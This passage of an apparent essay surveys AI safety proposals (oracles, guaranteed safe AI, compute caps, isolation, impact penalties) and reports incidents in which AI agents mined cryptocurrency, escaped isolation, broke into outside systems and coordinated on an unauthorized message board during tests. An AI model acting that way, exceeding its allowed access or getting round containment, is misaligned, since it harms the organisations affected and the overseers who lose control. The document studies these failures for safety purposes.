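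Fischer replied that ordinary security is much easier than defending against a superintelligent opponent. Here, people could keep the oracle's computer off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. He thought removing the deliberate danger would be extremely useful even if the accidental one remained. Gwern doubted that people would be so careful, since they had already connected language models to the internet. Fischer agreed that his method does nothing about competition between AI developers.

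Gwern also argued that where unsafe answers are common, a very small amount of malicious choice is enough to cause harm. For example, an oracle might influence only the choice between two respectable databases, MongoDB and PostgreSQL. If people are more likely to leave MongoDB insecure, the oracle can exploit this by recommending MongoDB every time and giving true reasons.

Another commenter answered that Fischer's method doesn't let the oracle make any single decision freely. If two answers survive the random rule, the oracle chooses between two random plans, which may use the same database. This weakens the example, but the oracle can still influence the choice. If half of all acceptable plans use MongoDB, there is a 75% chance that at least one of two random plans uses it, compared with 50% for a single random plan. If 10,000 plans survive, about 5,000 of them use MongoDB, and the oracle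 can freely choose whether to use it. When half the acceptable answers are unsafe, no value of m helps, but a better specification would, such as one that requires a new password for every database.

Fischer and Gwern mean different things by "dangerous". Fischer means answers carefully optimized for a hostile goal, which could well be rare. Gwern also includes answers that are merely careless, which are common in the software cases. Most of the GenProg patches that passed their tests were wrong, and some of Claude Opus 4's faster programs had lost their memory protection. These searches did not sample evenly from all acceptable programs, and a missing security check is much less serious than a takeover. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that a random acceptable answer is safe.

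Fischer limits his claim to modest goals. He says a request for 10^30 paperclips would go badly even without a malicious oracle, because almost any way of making that many would be destructive. Another commenter applied the same reasoning to pivotal acts, most of which would involve technology powerful enough to take over the world. Many acceptable answers to such tasks could be dangerous, so the method's main assumption would fail. A third thought the method would probably be safe for obtaining formal proofs, but that these would not be pivotal. Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with much the same trade-off between safety and usefulness.

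### Changing what the oracle is rewarded for

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose two designs that also cover predictions, which no checker can confirm in advance. Unlike Fischer, they assume the oracle tries to maximize a reward people have defined.

Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Most of the time, people switch the oracle off without a reward and then read its answer. Occasionally, at random, a machine hides the answer from everyone, waits for the event and scores the prediction. The oracle can't base its answer on which will happen, so its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the answer. It would gain no reward by manipulating readers.

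In their small experiment, a neural network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a public prediction of 10.5 would come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, which was right if nobody saw it, but making that prediction public raised the profit to 7.8.

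The design works only for questions whose answers an automatic system can eventually score without the oracle tampering with that system. If the machine hides an answer, people must not ask another oracle the same question. The first oracle might predict that they will, and its answer would then be based on a world in which people do read an answer.

Their *low-bandwidth oracle* chooses from a short list of answers that people believe are safe, such as "yes" and "no". Its reward has to depend on one answer at a time, or it might spread a harmful plan over a series of harmless-looking replies. Several oracles could do the same together. If people consider any five-bit message safe and ask two oracles for five bits each, they receive a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can check and reward the first oracle's half before they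 run the second.

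## Side effects outside the answer, and attempts to specify them

Checking only an answer doesn't show how a system found it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists the four checks behind their verdict on the November proof: that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved that statement, and that the proof was valid. All four results would have been the same if the system had found the proof on stolen computers.

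### Minsky's machine

Writers on AI risk have long used the Riemann hypothesis to illustrate this danger. Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* credits Marvin Minsky with the original suggestion that a program designed to settle the hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers.

The attribution to Minsky rests on other people's recollections. Longterm Wiki quotes a 2015 passage in which the engineer Eric Drexler recalls a conversation with Minsky from about 1990. In that version, the machine was trying to play perfect chess, and turning the universe's resources into computers was a possible subgoal. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* attributes the scenario to Minsky only as a possibility. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the scenario widely known, using a machine that converts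 the solar system into computing hardware.

The reasoning is a case of cost pressure. Suppose each computer has a 1% chance of finding a proof within a year, independently of the others. With n computers, the chance of success is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is 63% for 100 computers and 99.996% for 1,000. It never reaches 100%, so a machine designed only to maximize it always gains by adding another computer, no matter who owns it. Even after finding a proof, the machine might seek more computers to check it again.

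The argument assumes a machine that maximizes without limit and can take more resources. A machine that stopped looking for computers once its chance of success reached 99% would need 459, so it would have no reason to take more if its owner had supplied 500.

### The proof of November 2026

Levent Alpöge, who announced the proof, is a mathematician at Anthropic. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that he obtained it by patiently prompting one of the company's unreleased models. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated work guided by an expert. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's own account at length. He says he chose the direction by combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and that Claude far outpaced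 him near the end.

The amount of computing used is unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), a blog post from the day of the announcement, notes that Alpöge had not disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure he used.

There appear to be no reports that Claude acquired computers it had not been given or reached outside systems while working on the proof. Outsiders would find it hard to confirm that it did neither without knowing what it had been given. According to Anthropic, an earlier attempt to resolve the hypothesis, requested in August, failed but produced a new partial result, which was a welcome byproduct. Claude volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

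The announcement itself also affected Alessandro Masullo's plans, which neither the theorem nor its checker covered. Masullo had been writing a proof of the same hypothesis without AI, and other mathematicians had been reading his draft for months. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted the 940-page draft, a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

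One harmless outcome is weak evidence about how often such projects go wrong. Even if each had a 90% chance of causing serious harm, about one in ten would still cause none. The proof does refute the strongest version of the scenario, in which any system able to settle the hypothesis would seize the world's resources in the process. But the project did not meet the conditions of Minsky's thought experiment, which concerned a machine that maximizes one goal on its own, because Alpöge prompted and redirected the model over months.

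Eliezer Yudkowsky sees the proof as a warning about capability. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind it to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. If he is right, the project's most important consequence is the system that remains after the proof is finished, and no condition on the proof could cover that. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, also raises the opposite possibility, that skill at the hardest mathematics doesn't extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

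### Agents that acted outside their tasks

Other AI agents have caused serious side effects while working on tasks with checkable answers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the training report for Alibaba's agent model ROME, states that the model diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency during training, although this was not part of any task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got past their isolation controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

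The two companies' disclosures have drawn regulators' attention. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal EU investigations could begin as early as December, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

In Anthropic's tests, the models had to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. The answer was easy to check because it either matched the flag or didn't. The prompt set no limits on where the models could look. It also stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access, so they mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

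OpenAI is harsher about its own case and calls the behaviour misaligned. Most of the agents already had the right flag, in many cases days before the intrusion ended. Some carried on because they had read the public description of the test, which also required solvers to obtain the flag in the intended way, and they believed the flag alone would not pass. OpenAI's version of the checker had no such requirement, and the whole effort did not raise their scores.

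When a specification covers only the answer, the obvious remedy is to add a condition on how the system finds it. Here, the agents' belief that there was such a condition prolonged the harm, because they looked for a way to satisfy the checker instead of doing the work it was meant to confirm.

Anthropic's review also illustrates how little can be learned from a few clean runs. Its staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorized access, or about one in 23,500. If runs went wrong independently at that rate, a reviewer of 1,000 runs would have a 96% chance of finding none. The runs were not really independent, since four of the six came from the same test. Reviewing many runs of tests that seldom lead to unauthorized access would therefore be even less informative.

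### Agents with tools and programs that return text

A program that only returns text has fewer ways to affect the world than an agent with tools. Running it uses electricity and machine time, and its timing may leak secrets. Its other effects depend on what people or other software do with the text. An agent with tools can send messages, change files or start other programs before it gives an answer, and rejecting the answer doesn't undo those actions.

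Minsky's machine could seize computers only if it were an agent. If it could only return text, it would have to persuade someone to give it computers, and most oracle proposals try to remove this danger of persuasion.

Checking can blur this distinction, because compiling a Lean file or testing a GenProg patch can run the solver's text before anyone has accepted it. A prover that had to write millions of lines of Lean without compiling its unfinished proofs to find errors would be at a severe disadvantage, so the strongest provers will probably be agents with at least one tool.

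### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to include an AI system's effects on the world in the specification. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

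For a system π, a world model M and a set Φ of acceptable histories of the world, the guarantee can take the form

P_M(the history under π is in Φ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The model assigns the probability, and ε is the risk people are willing to accept. If they are unsure which model is right, they can require the same bound to hold for every model in a set. Since Φ contains whole histories instead of answers, it can exclude a history in which the system steals a data centre and then returns a correct proof. This works only if M represents data centres and who owns them.

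Tegmark and Omohundro made a stronger claim a year earlier in *Provably safe systems: the only path to controllable AGI*. They argue that even a superintelligent system cannot do what is mathematically impossible, so people should run powerful AI only on hardware and software that provably meet human requirements. In their view, weaker methods leave gaps that a sufficiently intelligent system would eventually find.

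That argument also makes their own proposal harder. If a superintelligent system will find any gap, it will also find whatever the proof's model of the hardware omits. Human researchers discovered Spectre and Rowhammer, which broke assumptions that most engineers had considered safe. A proof would make a superintelligent system controllable only if the model omitted nothing the system could use.

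### A shuttle that is safe on dry roads

A driverless shuttle shows how a proof can fail through an omitted variable. Suppose its sensors detect stationary obstacles 40 metres ahead, and its brakes engage half a second after it detects one. If v is its speed in metres per second and a is its deceleration under full braking, it stops within

0.5v + v²/(2a) metres.

The world model sets the braking deceleration, a, at 8 metres per second squared, which is reasonable for a dry road, and has no variable for the weather. The safety specification requires the shuttle to stop within 40 metres, and an optimizer looks for the highest speed that satisfies it. Solving 0.5v + v²/16 = 40 gives v = 21.6 metres per second, or 78 km/h, and a verifier can prove that the shuttle never hits anything.

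The value of a might fall to 4 on a wet road and to 1 on ice. The table compares the optimizer's choice with a speed of 15, which a cautious engineer might have picked without calculation.

| Road | a | Distance to stop from 21.6 m/s | Distance to stop from 15 m/s | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 | 40 m | 22 m | 21.6 m/s |
| Wet | 4 | 69 m | 36 m | 16.0 m/s |
| Icy | 1 | 244 m | 120 m | 8.5 m/s |

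In the rain, the optimized shuttle would still be travelling at 55 km/h when it reached the obstacle. The proof is correct, since the shuttle does stop in time at the assumed deceleration. The engineer's speed is safe in the rain because it happens to leave a margin. The optimizer used that margin to go faster because the margin had no value on a dry road.

The omission is easy to fix once someone notices it. The verifier can treat a as any value from 4 to 8 and require the shuttle to stop in every case, which lowers its speed by about a quarter. Covering ice as well lowers the speed by about 60%. Even then, the model assumes that obstacles stay still, that the sensors always see 40 metres and that the brakes are in good repair.

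### The model as the new gap

Critics argue that guaranteed safe AI moves the difficulty into the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson accepts that proofs can give strong guarantees about software, but doubts that they will do so for the physical world. The threats people most fear from AI involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Even a good model would require accurate measurements of the world's current state. People would also have to keep inspecting physical equipment, because a proof about a lock or a sensor stops applying when the device wears out or someone tampers with it.

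Dickson also doubted that AI would speed up formal verification soon enough to matter. That objection became outdated in 2026 for mathematics and for much software. The other objections largely remain, because a faster prover doesn't reveal which variables a model has left out.

Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to describe everything. It can make pessimistic assumptions, such as the worst deceleration in a range, and for a narrow task it only has to cover the part of the world the task affects. People can also monitor a system while it runs and switch to a simpler, safer controller when the world stops matching the model. For example, if the wheels began to slip, the monitor could lower the shuttle's speed limit.

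This is a good reply for shuttles, power grids and other systems that engineers already model well. It is less convincing for a general-purpose agent, since the people writing the model may not know which parts of the world the agent will affect. In the security tests, for example, Anthropic and its contractor believed the environment contained only fictional companies, so any model they had written would probably have left out the real ones. Monitoring also has to work in time, and the shuttle would have no warning of a patch of ice just after a dry stretch of road.

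Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification and writes a newsletter about guaranteed safe AI, treats proof as one layer of defence among several. In his view, a proof is useful if it removes some kinds of failure, even if the model is incomplete. As with independent proof kernels, the layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If a proof and a simulation both assume dry roads and the road test takes place in summer, all three will miss the effect of rain. Dougherty's position seems easier to defend than Tegmark and Omohundro's because it doesn't need a complete model, but it also offers much less assurance.

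The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. Its intended applications include energy networks, telecommunications and clinical trials, where engineers or scientists already have useful models. The most impressive verification results of 2026, Anthropic's no-crash proofs for 123 libraries, are narrower. They rely on a model of a processor and of Linux, and proofs on that scale about an AI agent's effects on the outside world would need a far larger model.

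### Limiting computing power

Some safety measures need much less knowledge of the world. A fixed limit on computing would remove the reason for Minsky's machine to seize hardware, if the limit is part of its goal. For example, if the goal is to find a proof using at most 500 computers for a year, a 501st computer would be useless. If the limit is only a fact about the equipment, the machine still has a reason to get around it. Even a limit in the goal has to specify whose computing counts, or the machine could get someone else to run the calculation.

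OpenAI's investigation gives some evidence for such limits. Agents that used more reasoning effort tended to take greater risks, and the ones that drove the incident used an extremely large amount. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorized message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

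A lower limit on effort would probably have ended many of these runs before they did harm, with no loss of correct answers. But the evidence is only a correlation, and task difficulty could explain it, since very hard tasks both take longer and give an agent more reason to look for another way to pass. OpenAI also blames the lack of a safe way to give up. Letting agents stop and report failure might help as much as such a limit, though an agent with aims of its own could then choose which tasks to fail.

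A limit on each agent also doesn't limit what the group can do. The OpenAI agents pooled their work across runs that were supposed to be separate. If agents can share what they find, a hundred of them with an hour each can do much of what one agent could do in a hundred hours.

Limits do the most harm on the problems people most want solved. A cap that ended work on the Riemann hypothesis after the failed attempt in August would have prevented the proof in November.

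### Cutting off the network

An agent with no route to other computers can't break into them, so isolation is a strong measure when it is real. In Anthropic's tests, the prompt described isolation that didn't exist. OpenAI reports a similar incident in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular, which told OpenAI's models they had no internet access when a configuration error had given them access. In OpenAI's larger incident, the controls did exist, but the agents got past them.

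Falsely telling a model that it is isolated may be worse than saying nothing about isolation. The false statement gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic suggests that Claude might have behaved differently when it encountered real systems if the prompt had said that it had internet access.

Isolation also needs monitoring, because failures can go unnoticed for a long time. In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. The people who later led the response did not learn how significant this was, and the alert that exposed the full intrusion came on July 19. In Anthropic's case, the two affected organizations it had reached had not detected anything. Anthropic now recommends testing every route to the internet before a run and watching the logs during it.

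Anthropic thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems it could attack. Such a statement would be a frame condition in plain English, with no verifier to enforce it, so it would rely on the model's willingness to comply. The three models in the incidents differed in that willingness. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign, but each model faced a different test, so the comparison is weak.

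### Penalizing impact

Another approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the world, without listing the forbidden changes. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure change by how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. In simplified form, the score is

R − λD, where D = (1/n) Σᵢ |Vᵢ(act) − Vᵢ(wait)|.

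R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Vᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i after acting or after doing nothing. The penalty is as large for gaining abilities as for losing them. Seizing a data centre would make the agent better at almost any goal, so it would incur a large penalty even if the designers had never thought of data centres.

Suppose an agent looking for a proof can either use its assigned computers, for a reward of 10 and a change D of 1, or seize a data centre and finish sooner, for a reward of 12 and a change D of 50. Doing nothing scores zero.

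| λ | Score with assigned computers | Score with the data centre | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.99 | 11.5 | seize the data centre |
| 1 | 9 | −38 | use the assigned computers |
| 20 | −10 | −988 | do nothing |

Any λ between about 0.04 and 10 gives the desired behaviour here. In practice, designers don't know this range in advance, but they can start with a very high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, so that early mistakes are at least harmless. The method needs an estimate of each Vᵢ but not a full world model. It does not penalize changes that affect none of the chosen goals.

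The evidence comes mainly from games. In small grid worlds, agents with this penalty avoided harmful shortcuts such as disabling their own off-switch. In a follow-up using SafeLife, a larger game in which patterns grow and spread by themselves, the penalty prevented many side effects with a modest loss in task performance. These agents were far simpler than the ones that broke into Hugging Face, so the results are weak evidence of whether the method would have stopped them.

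A side-effect penalty can also create perverse incentives, depending on what it compares the world with. In a 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent had never acted, an intact vase counts as a side effect. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes the incentive, because doing nothing leaves a rescued vase intact.

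A penalty on all change also penalizes the effects people want. A cure for a common disease would change far more of the world than a failed attempt to find one. If a system only returns text, its designers must decide whether to count what readers do with the answer. If they count it, the penalty favors a proof that nobody can use, but if they don't, a plan that leads its readers into disaster incurs no penalty.
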